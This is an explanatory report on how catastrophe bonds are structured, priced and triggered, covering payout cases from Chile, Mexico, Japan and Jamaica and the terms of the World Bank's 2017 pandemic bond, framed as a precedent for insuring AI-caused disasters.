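# Catastrophe bonds and the World Bank pandemic bond as precedents for transferring AI disaster risk

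## How a catastrophe bond works

A catastrophe bond is a bond whose investors lose some or all of their principal if a defined disaster occurs. In return, they earn a high coupon, the bond's regular interest payment. The sponsor, usually an insurer but sometimes a government or a large company, buys the protection. Most catastrophe bonds cover hurricanes and earthquakes. At the end of 2025, investors held $61.3 billion of catastrophe bonds and closely related securities, according to the *Q4 2025 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026) from Artemis, a trade publication that tracks the market. Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026) reports another $11.3 billion of new issues in the second quarter of 2026, a record. The World Bank first used the instrument for pandemics in 2017. Since 2025, several authors have proposed using it for disasters caused by AI systems,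 building on the structure insurers developed for wind and earthquakes.

Insurers turned to the capital markets after Hurricane Andrew struck Florida and the Gulf Coast in 1992. The storm did $27 billion of damage, of which insurance covered $15.5 billion, and eight insurers failed, according to the Chicago Fed's *Catastrophe Bonds* (2018). (The Grantham Research Institute's *What role do catastrophe bonds play in managing the physical risks* (2024) puts the number of failures at eleven, and Fortune's *A New Way to Bet on Disasters* (1997) puts it at twelve.) Insurers normally protect themselves against such losses by buying reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. But after Andrew many reinsurers cut back on coastal risk, and insurers still looking for cover bid its price up by as much as 100 percent, Fortune reported. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Insurance-Linked Securities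 and Catastrophe Bonds* (2022) explains that sponsors turned to the capital markets because of their size. A hurricane that would use up a large part of all reinsurers' capital is a minor event relative to the world's stock and bond markets. The deal that most people regard as the first catastrophe bond, George Town Re, closed on 23 December 1996, though the Chicago Fed dates the market from 1997.

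### Where the money goes

Braun and Kousky describe the usual steps in *Catastrophe Bonds* (2021). The sponsor first sets up a special purpose vehicle, a shell company with the legal authority to act as an insurer. The vehicle is "bankruptcy remote", so neither the sponsor nor the investors are harmed if the other side goes bankrupt. It signs a reinsurance contract with the sponsor and sells bonds to investors for the full amount of the cover. The vehicle puts the investors' cash into safe assets, today mostly funds that hold short-term US government debt, and keeps these in a trust account as collateral.

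The investors then receive a coupon made up of the return on the collateral, which is roughly the risk-free rate, and a premium paid by the sponsor. If a disaster meets the trigger, the contract's test of whether a payout is due, the vehicle sells collateral and gives the proceeds to the sponsor. If no such disaster occurs before the end of the bond's term, which is three years on average, the investors get their principal back.

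In November 2010, the US insurer American Family Mutual sponsored a bond called Mariah Re as protection against tornadoes and severe thunderstorms. Investors put up $100 million, and the insurer agreed to pay them $6.25 million a year on top of what the collateral earned. The cover began once the insurance industry's estimated losses from such storms passed $825 million, the attachment point. The insurer would then receive a dollar for each further dollar of industry loss, up to the full $100 million at $925 million, the exhaustion point. Some bonds instead pay the full amount at the attachment point. Contracts also differ on whether a single event must cross the threshold or a year's events may add up to it.

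### What the cover costs

Nobody can price such a bond from past losses alone, because the worst disasters are too rare. A specialist modelling firm therefore simulates many thousands of possible years and reports how often the bond would pay. The attachment probability is the chance, in a given year, that investors lose anything at all. The exhaustion probability is the chance that they lose everything. Expected loss is the modelled average share of principal lost per year, and for a bond that pays on a sliding scale it is the average, across the covered slice, of the chance that losses get that far:

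EL = (1 / (E − A)) × ∫ P(L > x) dx, taken from x = A to x = E

Here L is the loss that the contract measures, A is the attachment point and E is the exhaustion point. The American Academy of Actuaries gives the example of an imaginary coastal insurer whose bond covers part of its hurricane losses between $800 million and $1 billion. The model gives a 1.11 percent chance that losses exceed $800 million and a 1 percent chance that they exceed $1 billion, so the expected loss must fall between those two percentages, at about 1.05 percent. For a bond that pays all or nothing, the expected loss equals the attachment probability.

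Investors want to be paid more than their expected loss, and the market expresses how much more as a multiple, which is the coupon above the risk-free rate divided by the expected loss. If a $100 million bond has an expected annual loss of 2 percent and a multiple of 3, the coupon is 6 percentage points above the risk-free rate, and the sponsor pays $6 million a year. With government bills yielding 4 percent, investors would earn 10 percent in a year without a payout. Of the sponsor's $6 million, $2 million matches the average annual payout and $4 million compensates investors for bearing the risk. If the bond pays out either in full or not at all, the chance of a payout over three years is just under 6 percent. A sponsor that has no disaster in those three years will have paid $18 million.

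No formula sets the multiple at three times the expected loss. The American Academy of Actuaries attributes it mainly to uncertainty. The expected loss is small, but the model behind it is based on few real events, and investors charge for the chance that it is wrong. They also charge for the difficulty of selling the bond quickly. Herrmann and Hibbeln, cited in the OECD's *Benefits and challenges of developing catastrophe bond markets in Asia*, estimate that part at 0.98 percentage points, about a fifth of the total compensation for risk.

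The bonds' main attraction is that hurricanes do not follow the stock market. An investor who already owns shares and corporate debt can add storm risk without much increasing the danger of losing on everything at once, and will accept a lower coupon in return. The Chicago Fed notes, as an exception, that a great earthquake in the San Francisco Bay Area could hit catastrophe bonds and share prices together. Coupons also depend on how much money investors are willing to put into the bonds. Artemis' *Q1 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026) describes coupons above the risk-free rate as still falling from their 2023 highs.

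Issuing the bond also costs money for lawyers, modellers and the vehicle. Sponsors spread this expense over several years and over large sums. The smallest bond issued in 2020 was $50 million, and the average was more than $230 million.

### Four kinds of trigger

An indemnity trigger uses the sponsor's actual loss, as ordinary reinsurance does. An industry loss trigger uses the total loss of all insurers, which an outside firm estimates from their reports. A modelled loss trigger uses an estimate of the sponsor's loss, which an outside firm produces by entering a storm's track and strength and a list of the sponsor's insured property into a computer model. A parametric trigger uses a measured quantity, such as wind speed at named weather stations or the magnitude of an earthquake, rather than a loss.

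Every trigger except indemnity exposes the sponsor to substantial basis risk, the risk that the payout will be larger or smaller than the loss. In a hypothetical example, two insurers, Eastern and Western, cover neighbouring stretches of coast, and each has sponsored a $100 million bond. A hurricane comes ashore over marsh and farmland in Eastern's territory, with winds of 125 miles an hour, and costs Eastern $20 million. It then weakens to 105 miles an hour and stalls for a day over the city where Western sells most of its policies, which cover flooding. Western loses $320 million. All insurers together lose $6 billion.

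| Trigger | The contract's test | Eastern (lost $20 million) receives | Western (lost $320 million) receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indemnity | The sponsor's own loss, from $200 million to $300 million | Nothing | $100 million |
| Industry loss | All insurers' losses reach $5 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Modelled loss | The same slice as for indemnity, but on the model's estimate ($30 million for Eastern, $240 million for Western) | Nothing | $40 million |
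| Parametric | Wind of 120 miles an hour at a station in the sponsor's territory | $100 million | Nothing |

In the same storm, Eastern's parametric bond pays five times what Eastern lost, while Western's pays nothing for a ruined city because the wind had dropped before the water rose. The industry loss trigger happens to serve Western well, but Western would have received nothing if industry losses had totaled $4.9 billion. Eastern's windfall is no bargain in the long run, because the coupon it pays reflects every storm that could trip the station, including the many that would do Eastern little harm.

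A sponsor can reduce the mismatch between payout and loss by choosing the trigger carefully. In 2013, New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority sponsored a $200 million bond whose payout depended on water height at tidal gauges. It picked gauges whose readings closely track flooding in its subway tunnels.

Sponsors that accept basis risk mainly gain faster payment. The Chicago Fed calculates that bonds with indemnity triggers take two to three years on average to pay after a disaster, because adjusters must first settle and verify the claims. Industry loss and parametric bonds take about three months. Sponsors of bonds with modelled loss triggers also don't have to wait for claims, but Braun and Kousky found that these triggers had almost disappeared from the market by 2021.

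Parametric triggers also leave the least room for dispute, since an independent agency usually takes and publishes the reading. Disputes can still occur. In Mexico, a payout was delayed for three months because storm chasers' air-pressure readings differed from the official figures. Industry loss estimates involve more judgement. Mariah Re's investors went from a partial loss to a total one when the estimating firm reclassified one Kansas storm from "non-metro" to "metro". With an indemnity trigger, investors depend on the sponsor's own records, which they cannot easily inspect.

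That dependence creates moral hazard, the temptation to take less care once somebody else bears the loss. An insurer with an indemnity bond could write riskier policies or approve doubtful claims. Researchers have not settled whether insurers do this. Of the five studies the OECD cites, three claim to find signs of it and two find that investors do not charge for it when the bonds are first sold.

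Industry loss and parametric triggers largely remove this temptation, because one insurer has little influence over the industry's total losses and none over the wind. With these triggers, investors worry instead about who takes the measurements. A government that sponsors a bond might press its own weather service for a favorable reading, so investors look for an independent data provider and an independent calculation agent, the firm that decides whether the trigger has been met. The measuring equipment also has to survive the disaster. In the market's early days, strong gusts knocked out ordinary wind gauges, and the only readings came from stations that had missed the worst of the storm.

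Insurers use indemnity triggers more than any other kind, even though the alternatives are quicker and cleaner. Indemnity bonds made up 49 percent of issuance from 1997 to 2017, against 33 percent for industry loss and 14 percent for parametric, and Reinsurance News treated it as unusual when industry loss led in the third quarter of 2025. An insurer cares most about having its own losses covered, and US accounting rules let it book the deal as reinsurance only if the trigger is indemnity. Governments lean towards parametric triggers because they have no portfolio of policies to measure, and much of what a disaster costs them, such as police overtime and lost tax revenue, never appears as an insurance claim.

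### Full collateral

A reinsurer may be unable to pay if it is in financial trouble, which is most likely in the year an insurer needs the money most. A catastrophe bond removes that risk because the whole payout is already in the trust account before any storm forms.

This works only if the collateral is safe. Before 2008, the vehicles often held riskier assets and relied on an investment bank to cover any shortfall. Lehman Brothers was the guarantor for four bonds when it collapsed in September 2008. Their prices fell, and no one issued a new catastrophe bond until January 2009. Funds holding US Treasury debt then became the standard collateral. World Bank bonds can work differently. *What is a Disaster Relief Bond* (2023), from the Central Asian regional cooperation programme CAREC, explains that the Bank may use the investors' money for its own lending. In that case there is no separate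 collateral account, and the sponsor relies on the Bank's AAA credit rating.

This kind of safety is expensive because it gives up the saving that ordinary insurers get from backing many unrelated risks with the same capital. Suppose a reinsurer sells ten contracts of $100 million on unrelated disasters around the world, each with a 2 percent chance per year of a total loss. With $300 million of capital, it can pay in full unless four or more of the disasters strike in the same year, which has a chance of about 1 in 33,000. Ten catastrophe bonds offering the same cover would lock up $1 billion. At the multiple of 3 from the earlier example, bond investors would receive $40 million a year beyond expected losses. Even if the reinsurer's shareholders demanded 10 percent above the risk-free rate on their capital, that premium would be only $30 million a year.

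Reinsurance loses its capital advantage when the risks are not independent. If all ten contracts cover the same extreme hurricane on the same coast, one storm can trigger claims for the full $1 billion, so the reinsurer has to hold a dollar of capital for each dollar of cover, as with the bond. Braun and Kousky argue that this is roughly true of the rarest and largest losses. Reinsurers' shareholders often want a higher return than bond investors do, so the bond can be cheaper at that level. Sponsors therefore use bonds for the top of their cover, for events expected once in 50 or 100 years, and buy ordinary reinsurance below it.

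Locking up collateral after a disaster creates another cost. In an example from the American Academy of Actuaries, a hurricane strikes in the final year of a hypothetical insurer's three-year, $120 million indemnity bond. Because claims come in slowly, the collateral must stay locked up for two more years until an outside actuary certifies the final loss. The insurer then receives $60 million, and the investors get back the other $60 million. During those two years, the investors cannot use their money, and the 5 percent coupon still costs $6 million a year even though the bond no longer covers new storms.

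## The payout record of hurricane and earthquake bonds since the 1990s

A parametric bond pays out based only on a measurement, so the parties have to agree beforehand who takes the measurement, where, by what date, and how much the bond pays for each value. Since 2008, several large earthquakes and hurricanes and one bankruptcy have tested such agreements.

### How an earthquake sets a payout

In March 2023, the World Bank issued a $350 million bond that covered Chile against earthquakes for three years. Chile paid an annual premium of 4.75 percent of the cover, or about $16.6 million. The prospectus, *Issuance of US$350,000,000 Floating Rate Catastrophe-Linked Capital at Risk Notes*, sets out the trigger in full.

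The readings came from the US Geological Survey. AIR Worldwide, a catastrophe modelling firm, served as calculation agent. If the Survey had too little data, AIR could use data from four other bodies, in this order: the Global CMT earthquake catalogue, the GFZ research centre in Potsdam, the Swiss Seismological Service and the seismological centre at the University of Chile. Placing the Chilean centre last suits investors who worry that a government might pressure its own scientists.

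The contract covered a rectangle around Chile and divided it into squares, each one degree or half a degree of latitude and longitude across. For every square, and for each range of depths below it, a data file listed three magnitudes, here called M1, M2 and M3. The parties could therefore set a lower bar for a shallow earthquake under a city than for a deep one under empty sea. Once AIR knew the square and the depth, the magnitude M fixed the share of the $350 million that Chile would receive:

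- below M1: nothing
- from M1 up to M2: 30% + 40% × (M − M1) / (M2 − M1)
- from M2 up to M3: 70% + 30% × (M − M2) / (M3 − M2)
- M3 or above: 100%

Suppose the three magnitudes for a square are 8.0, 8.4 and 8.8 (invented figures). AIR rounds the Survey's magnitude to the nearest tenth before applying the formula.

| Magnitude reported | After rounding | Share of the bond | Chile receives |
|---|---|---|---|
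| 7.94 | 7.9 | 0% | Nothing |
| 7.95 | 8.0 | 30% | $105 million |
| 8.20 | 8.2 | 50% | $175 million |
| 8.60 | 8.6 | 85% | $297.5 million |
| 8.80 | 8.8 | 100% | $350 million |

The sliding scale makes the steps above M1 smaller, but at M1 a difference of a hundredth of a magnitude can change the payout by $105 million. Seismologists revise their estimates for weeks or months after an earthquake, so the contract also had to specify which estimate counts. Chile first had to send AIR a notice. AIR then waited until at least 14 days after the earthquake, used the Survey's most recent figures on that day, and disregarded later revisions. It had five business days to report, and its report was final unless someone pointed out a manifest error within three business days of publication. The World Bank would then cut the investors' principal on a monthly interest date. If AIR used all its time, that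 date fell roughly four to nine weeks after the earthquake, though Chile could in some circumstances ask for the money sooner.

AIR was not fully independent, since it had built the risk model that investors relied on when they bought the bond and was free to do other business with the World Bank and Chile. But the terms left it almost no discretion. It had to look up the Survey's figures and do the arithmetic, with no duty to check whether the figures were right.

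If AIR could not get adequate data from the Survey or any of the four backups, it had 30 business days to find a replacement source. If it failed, the World Bank would repay the investors and Chile would lose its cover, however bad the damage. The definition of a covered earthquake excluded only one human cause, nuclear explosions. An earthquake did not count if a Chilean or international agency reported a nuclear explosion within ten kilometres of the epicentre during the hour before.

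### From Lehman to Mexico

Investors in a catastrophe bond can also lose money if its collateral falls in value. Lehman Brothers guaranteed four bonds against this risk. It collected the collateral's earnings, paid each bond's issuing vehicle a steady rate of interest in exchange, and promised to make up any fall in the collateral's value. When Lehman went bankrupt, the vehicles were left with only the collateral, some of which was worth less than the investors' principal, so investors faced losses even though no storm or earthquake had met a trigger. The Treasury funds that became standard collateral afterwards hardly fluctuate in value, so they need no such guarantee.

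The World Bank issued the Chilean bond without a separate collateral account, so the bond still depended on a single institution, though one with a far stronger balance sheet than Lehman's.

Haiti's earthquake in January 2010 tested a parametric contract that was not a bond. Haiti had a policy with the Caribbean Catastrophe Risk Insurance Facility (CCRIF), a pool that the region's governments set up with the World Bank's help and that sells its members cover against earthquakes, storms and heavy rain. The payout depended broadly on the earthquake's magnitude, which seismologists could estimate at once, before any adjuster could have begun work in Port-au-Prince. CCRIF announced within hours that it would pay, according to *A Good Idea Executed Badly*, a critique of the World Bank's pandemic bond from the Center for Global Development, a think tank. The paper presents CCRIF as a better model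 than the bond.

In March 2011, the magnitude 9 earthquake off north-eastern Japan caused investors to lose all the principal in Muteki, a $300 million bond that protected Zenkyoren, the insurer of Japan's farm cooperatives. The bond's trigger used the shaking recorded at seismic stations across the country rather than the earthquake's magnitude. Recorded shaking tracks damage more closely than magnitude does, because the same earthquake shakes soft ground harder than rock, but measuring it requires many working instruments in the disaster area.

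The storm chasers' readings that delayed payment to Mexico came from Hurricanes Odile in 2014 and Patricia in 2015, according to the OECD. Patricia eventually cost investors $50 million, half of what they had put at risk on Mexico's Pacific hurricanes. The dispute arose even though nobody doubted that a very strong hurricane had struck. A hurricane is strongest in a small area near its centre, and official forecasters, such as the US National Hurricane Center, often have to estimate the pressure there at landfall from aircraft, satellites and any nearby ground stations. Someone with a barometer in the right place can therefore record a reading that casts doubt on the official figure.

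Mexico's earthquake cover worked more smoothly. On 7 September 2017, a magnitude 8.1 earthquake struck off the coast of Chiapas, in southern Mexico. According to the OECD, the bond sponsored by FONDEN, the government's disaster fund, paid $150 million five weeks later.

### Two hurricanes in Jamaica

Foreign donors paid the whole premium for Jamaica's first catastrophe bond in 2021, but Jamaica paid for the second itself. The second bond, issued in 2024, provided $150 million of cover for four hurricane seasons and paid investors 7 percentage points above the US Treasury rate, according to *Insights Financial Protection* (2024), a report by CVF-V20, a group of countries highly exposed to climate change. At that rate the cover cost about $10.5 million a year.

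The trigger divided Jamaica and the surrounding sea into 19 boxes and set a threshold for the storm's central pressure in each. Pressure falls as a hurricane gets stronger, so the bond paid out only if the storm's centre passed through a box while its pressure was at or below the threshold for that box. The smallest payout was 30 percent, or $45 million, and the amount rose on a sliding scale as the pressure fell.

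Hurricane Beryl reached Jamaica in July 2024, within months of the bond's issue. It passed just off the south coast with winds of around 140 miles an hour, and the government declared the whole island a disaster area, but the bond paid nothing. According to an early, unofficial analysis, Artemis' *Jamaica battered by hurricane Beryl, but IBRD catastrophe bond appears safe*, the storm's centre appeared to have crossed two boxes, with thresholds of 950 and 940 millibars. Beryl's pressure was above both thresholds, at 959 millibars at its closest approach, and soon rose to 961 and then 965.

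Accounts differ on how close Hurricane Beryl came to triggering a payout to Jamaica. Robert Muir-Wood of Moody's told Fortune that the pressure was "one or two millibars too high in one or two zones". Insurance Journal (2024) reported that Plenum Investments, a Zurich fund manager that held the bond, counted six boxes along the storm's path and found the pressure too high in all of them. According to Artemis' figures, the pressure was at least 9 millibars too high in the boxes Beryl crossed, but the next box had a threshold of 960 millibars, so a reading of 959 there would have triggered a payout. By that account, the storm was strong enough for a payout but passed slightly outside the box where it would have qualified.

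Jamaica's Ministry of Finance's *Update on the disaster risk financing instruments* defended the outcome. The bond was meant for a Category 5 or very intense Category 4 hurricane making landfall, and the ministry was certain that Beryl would have triggered it if the storm had come ashore or kept the strength it had a day earlier. Fortune's *Hurricane Beryl didn’t trigger a catastrophe bond, delivering a big win* (2024) reports that Caribbean heads of government called for such bonds to be examined. Jwala Rambarran, a former governor of Trinidad and Tobago's central bank, called the arrangement a one-way street for investors, who had earned 20 percent on catastrophe bonds the year before. *Jamaica's World Bank-brokered catastrophe bond fails to pay despite devastation* (2024), from the advocacy group Bretton Woods Project, added that damaging hurricanes in 2021 and 2022 had not triggered Jamaica's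 first bond either.

The World Bank replied that looser thresholds would cost more. Michael Bennett of its treasury told Fortune that such bonds are for rare disasters: "The parameter isn't the fine print, it is the print." Jamaica's current bond, issued in 2026, gives a rough idea of the price. It provides $200 million of cover for an annual premium of 6.75 percent, about 2.7 times the expected annual loss of 2.48 percent. At the same multiple, thresholds loose enough to raise the expected loss by one percentage point would cost Jamaica another $5.4 million a year. Whether that is worth paying depends on what else the money could buy, and Jamaica already had cheaper sources of cash for ordinary hurricanes, including contingency credit and its CCRIF policies.

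The reply answers the complaint that the thresholds were too strict, but it is a weaker answer to the complaint that the outcome could depend on which side of a line the storm's centre passed. Any grid has edges, and with a minimum payout of 30 percent, crossing one can change the payout by $45 million. A lower minimum would reduce that difference, but it would also allow small payouts, which defeat the purpose of covering only the worst storms.

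Hurricane Melissa, the kind of disaster the bond was meant for, hit Jamaica sixteen months after Beryl. It came ashore near New Hope, in the south-west, on 28 October 2025. The National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Melissa Tropical Cyclone Update* (2025) estimated its central pressure at 892 millibars and its winds at 185 miles an hour. The Weather Network's *305 km/h*, an article published after the Center's final report, gives the pressure at landfall as 897 millibars. The difference did not matter for Melissa, because both figures were well below the 950 and 940 millibars that Beryl's boxes had required for any payout. In a storm closer to a threshold, 5 millibars could have decided the payout.

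AIR confirmed nine days after landfall that Jamaica was due the full $150 million, according to the World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026). Business Insurance's *Jamaica to receive full $150 million cat bond payout* reported that the money would arrive by 1 December, 34 days after the storm. Bloomberg's *Jamaica Cat Bond Headed for Full Payout, World Bank Says* (2025) noted that no bond covering weather had paid out in full since Hurricane Ian hit Florida in 2022.

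CCRIF was even faster, though it provided less money. Within days it confirmed $70.8 million under Jamaica's cyclone policy, and it soon added $21.1 million under a separate policy for heavy rain, according to the World Bank's *Jamaica preparedness delivers after devastating hurricane* (2025). The rain policy covers a gap in the bond, because a storm's central pressure is a poor guide to how much rain will fall. Together, the payouts from the bond and the two policies came to about $242 million. After Beryl, the same pool had paid a record $44 million to Grenada and a smaller sum to Jamaica, while the bond paid nothing. A government that buys several contracts with different triggers is less exposed to the gaps in any one of them.

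### Why storms and earthquakes suit a parametric trigger

The sponsors and investors in these bonds could use the earthquake magnitudes and storm pressures that the US Geological Survey and the National Hurricane Center already published for scientists and emergency services. Neither agency gains or loses from a payout. Mexico's trouble with storm chasers shows that an impartial official reading may not settle the matter, because private instruments can produce conflicting readings. The Chilean contract dealt with this by ranking its data sources in advance, so private readings could not affect the payout.

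Payout speed also depends on what is being measured. A hurricane's pressure matters to the contract only while the storm is crossing the grid, and an earthquake releases its energy within minutes, whereas repair bills keep growing for months. The measurements can still take time to become final. According to Artemis, older parametric bonds relied on storm records that took weeks or months to finalize and sometimes changed after their first release, while Jamaica's 2024 bond used a version of the track data that comes out very soon after a storm. Chile's bond allowed two weeks for better figures. In both cases the parties gave up some accuracy by excluding later corrections, in exchange for a result that could not be reopened.

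Nobody can cause a great earthquake or steer a hurricane, so investors need not worry that the sponsor will bring about the payout, or that an enemy of the sponsor will study the thresholds and arrange an event that exceeds them. Sponsors also still have reason to prepare for disasters. The Center for Global Development argues that premiums encourage governments to plan, because insurers charge more when they expect to pay more. That argument fits insurance for actual losses better than it fits Chile's bond, whose premium depended on the chance of an earthquake of a given size and would not have fallen if Chile had strengthened every building in Santiago. But Chile would have kept the whole payout even if the strengthened buildings had survived unharmed, so it still had a strong incentive to strengthen them.

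The most demanding condition is a long record of past events. The models behind these bonds use instrument records of many smaller storms and earthquakes to help estimate the risk of large ones. In most regions, earthquakes become roughly ten times rarer with each whole step in magnitude, so a few decades of data on magnitude 5 and 6 earthquakes help modellers estimate how often a magnitude 8 will occur. The Center for Global Development says parametric insurance has mostly covered physical disasters because of this history of modelling. The estimates are still rough. AIR warned investors in the Chilean bond that scientists had reached no consensus on earthquake models and that other credible models could give materially different results.

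Rough estimates were still good enough to keep investors in the market after a total loss. In May 2026, seven months after Melissa, the World Bank sold Jamaica's third bond to 25 investors, up from 15 for the second, and the cover rose from $150 million to $200 million. The premium was 6.75 percent, slightly below the 7 percent of 2024, although the two bonds may not carry the same risk. The World Bank reports a modelled chance of some payout on the new bond of 3.86 percent a year, or about 15 percent over four years, so buyers who believe that estimate already expect to lose money on some such bonds.

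## The World Bank pandemic bond of 2017, its terms and its price

The World Bank created its pandemic bond in response to the Ebola epidemic that began in West Africa in 2014 and killed more than 11,000 people. Governments and aid agencies were slow to fund efforts to contain it, and the delay raised the cost. According to the Center for Global Development, the World Health Organization (WHO) put the cost of an effective response at $5 million in the first month, $71 million three months later and $490 million a month after that. Early money can prevent most of the loss from an epidemic. A hurricane, by contrast, has done most of its damage before any insurer could pay, so the payout funds repairs and a delay of a few weeks is bearable.

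Jim Yong Kim, a doctor who was then the Bank's president, concluded that nobody could rely on donors and national treasuries for emergency money. He presented the idea of a pandemic bond at Georgetown University in January 2015, according to Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank’s Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn’t Function as Hoped* (2020). In May 2016 the Bank announced the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility (PEF), the fund that the bond would insure. Michael Bennett of the Bank's treasury estimated that if the PEF had existed in 2014, it could have mobilised about $100 million by July, three months before money began to flow on that scale, according to Reuters' *World Bank launches 'pandemic bond' to tackle major outbreaks* (2017). On the WHO's figures, $100 million would have paid for the whole Ebola response while it cost $71 million, but for only about a fifth of it a month later.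 So even a rather slow payout would have improved on what happened, but it would have arrived only a few weeks before the cost of the response outgrew it.

The PEF had two parts, which the Bank called windows. Germany put the first €50 million into the cash window, and a steering body could spend that money at its discretion, including on diseases the insurance didn't cover. The insurance window consisted of $425 million of cover, which investors and insurers would pay only if an outbreak met the trigger. Japan and Germany were the steering body's first voting members, and Australia joined them later. The WHO and the World Bank attended without a vote.

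Any payout would go as a grant to countries eligible for help from the International Development Association (IDA), the Bank's fund for the poorest countries, or to agencies working there, such as the WHO and UNICEF. Recipients could spend it only on responding to an outbreak. A neighboring country with no cases yet could not get money to prepare.

The Bank also wanted to start a global market in pandemic insurance, and *Health as a “global public good”* (2017) describes the PEF as a first example meant to lead to it. The same article notes that the example was small, since the $500 million of cover that the Bank first planned equaled 0.8 percent of the $64.2 billion it committed to its borrowers in 2016.

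### Two classes of cover

On 28 June 2017 the Bank sold $320 million of bonds and arranged another $105 million of swaps. In these swaps, an insurance company collects a premium and promises to pay if an outbreak meets the trigger, but unlike a bondholder, it does not hand over the money in advance. Artemis reports that the swaps had the same trigger and payout terms as the bonds.

The cover came in two classes. Class A, with $225 million in bonds and $50 million in swaps, covered new strains of influenza and coronaviruses. Class B, with $95 million in bonds and $55 million in swaps, covered coronaviruses, filoviruses (the family that includes Ebola and Marburg) and three other diseases that people catch from animals: Lassa fever, Rift Valley fever and Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever.

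No single disease could draw the whole $425 million. Influenza could take at most the $275 million of Class A, and Ebola at most the $150 million of Class B. A coronavirus could reach both, but the terms capped its share of Class A at 16.67 percent, or one sixth. The most it could release was therefore

16.67% × $275 million + 100% × $150 million = $195.84 million

Class A was in effect an influenza bond with a small coronavirus clause.

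The size of the payout also depended on how many people had died. For a coronavirus, Class B investors could lose principal from 250 deaths, and Class A investors only above 2,500, according to Next Finance's *The Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility*. For Ebola, Class B investors would lose 30 percent of their principal at one threshold and 60 percent at a higher one. Updates in Artemis' *IBRD CAR 111-112* suggest that the higher threshold was below 1,400 deaths. Because the payout rose in steps rather than on a sliding scale like Chile's, a few more deaths could increase it by tens of millions of dollars.

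The bonds were due to mature on 15 July 2020, but the Bank could extend them month by month for up to a year. A hurricane is over in days, but an epidemic that began in May 2020 could not have met the trigger by July. Without an extension, investors would have got their money back during the epidemic.

### The conditions for a coronavirus payout

The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions a coronavirus outbreak had to meet to trigger a payout. Several use data from "IBRD/IDA countries". IBRD, the part of the Bank that issued the bonds, lends to middle-income countries such as China. Deaths in China therefore counted towards the trigger, though China could not receive any of the money.

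| Condition | The test | Outbreaks it would screen out |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | At least 250 on a rolling count | Those that have already died down |
| Deaths | At least 250 in IBRD/IDA countries for Class B, more than 2,500 for Class A | Small ones, and those confined to rich countries |
| Time | At least 12 weeks since the start | Those that health workers contain quickly |
| Spread | At least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries | National epidemics, however severe |
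| Confirmation | Confirmed cases above 20% of all reported cases | Clusters of illness that may have another cause |
| Growth | Cases in IBRD/IDA countries growing exponentially | Those past their peak |

The last column is partly inference, since the designers settled the terms in private. Conor Meenan, in *The future of pandemic financing*, an essay for the Centre for Disaster Protection, counts seven conditions. The seventh is probably the requirement, mentioned in Euromoney's *When will coronavirus Covid-19 trigger the World Bank’s pandemic bond?*, that the outbreak affect at least one IBRD/IDA country. Any outbreak that met the test on deaths would already have met that requirement.

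Other diseases had their own numbers. An influenza pandemic needed at least 5,000 confirmed infections within 42 days, for instance.

An outbreak had to pass every test at the same time, so each extra test made a payout less likely and the cover cheaper. If only half of the outbreaks that passed the first five tests also passed the sixth, adding the sixth would halve the expected loss and, at an unchanged multiple, the premium. Olga Jonas, an economist who worked at the Bank for three decades and became one of the bond's main critics, thinks this explains the whole design. She argues in Bloomberg Markets' *Do Pandemic Bonds Work?* that earlier triggers would have cost much more because models of the first weeks of an epidemic are so uncertain.

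#### The twelve weeks

The time condition delayed a payout more than any other condition. A two-week growth calculation and a few days of analysis followed the 12-week wait, so the Center for Global Development puts the minimum at more than 14 weeks. The swaps could then pay after five business days, but the bonds normally paid only on a monthly interest date.

One reason to wait is that early case counts fluctuate as doctors learn to recognise a disease and laboratories learn to test for it. Meenan suggests that the designers saw 12 weeks as a balance between speed and stable data. Another reason is that the PEF's stated purpose was to fill the gap between the first response and the arrival of large-scale aid, a later task than stopping an outbreak at its source. The cash window could fund that earlier task, though with far less money.

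The Bank advertised faster payouts than the contract allowed. According to the Center for Global Development, the Bank promised in a PEF brochure that the insurance window would pay "within days of an outbreak". Kim told an audience in 2017 that cash would go out with the first case of Ebola. The Center also says that the cost of fighting Ebola rose a hundredfold in roughly the time a payout would take. This slightly overstates the problem, because the rise took about four months and the minimum wait was nearer three and a half. But the rise was steepest in the fourth month, so the last few weeks of waiting were also the most expensive.

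Someone also has to decide when the 12 weeks begin. Seismologists can time an earthquake to the second, but the first human infection with a new virus usually goes unnoticed. For COVID-19, the Bank set the start at 31 December 2019, the day China informed the WHO.

#### The growth test

Sources describe the growth test in ways that are not quite equivalent. The World Bank says cases must grow at an exponential rate. The Government Actuary's Department's *Pandemic bonds* (2021) says the total must grow faster as time passes, and Meenan describes newly reported cases accelerating over a 12-week period. If an outbreak brings 100 new cases in one week, 200 in the next and 300 in the third, the total grows faster each week, but not exponentially. Under steady exponential growth, new cases would have doubled again to 400 in the third week.

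In its simplest form, a test for exponential growth fits the number of new cases per week, n, to the curve

n(t) = n(0) × e^(rt)

where t is the time in weeks, and checks whether the growth rate r is greater than zero. The outbreak in the example would pass, since its new cases are still rising. Artemis' account fits this reading, because it describes AIR Worldwide, the calculation agent, looking for a positive growth rate. The real calculation was more elaborate. AIR ran it for each week using the WHO's data for that week and the next, and Meenan explains that such erratic figures need some cleaning and smoothing before anyone can use them.

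The test also pooled cases across the IBRD/IDA countries, which could hide growing outbreaks in the poorest countries, the ones the PEF was meant to cover. Suppose new cases in a large middle-income country fell from 1,000 a week to 600 while those in the poorest countries rose from 50 to 200. The combined figure would fall from 1,050 to 800, so r would be negative and there would be no payout, even though cases in the poorest countries had quadrupled.

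Meenan doubts that investors asked for the growth test. No earlier bond had one, so investors would not have expected one, and it made their risk harder to understand. It seems more likely that the test was included to lower the cost and to limit payment to outbreaks that were still getting worse.

#### Whose numbers

The designers based the bond's trigger on case and death counts rather than the WHO's formal declaration of an international emergency, although some critics assumed that the bond depended on the declaration. Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan explain in *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response* that officials make such declarations partly on political and economic grounds, which no model can predict. Officials may also become more or less willing to declare an emergency once money depends on it.

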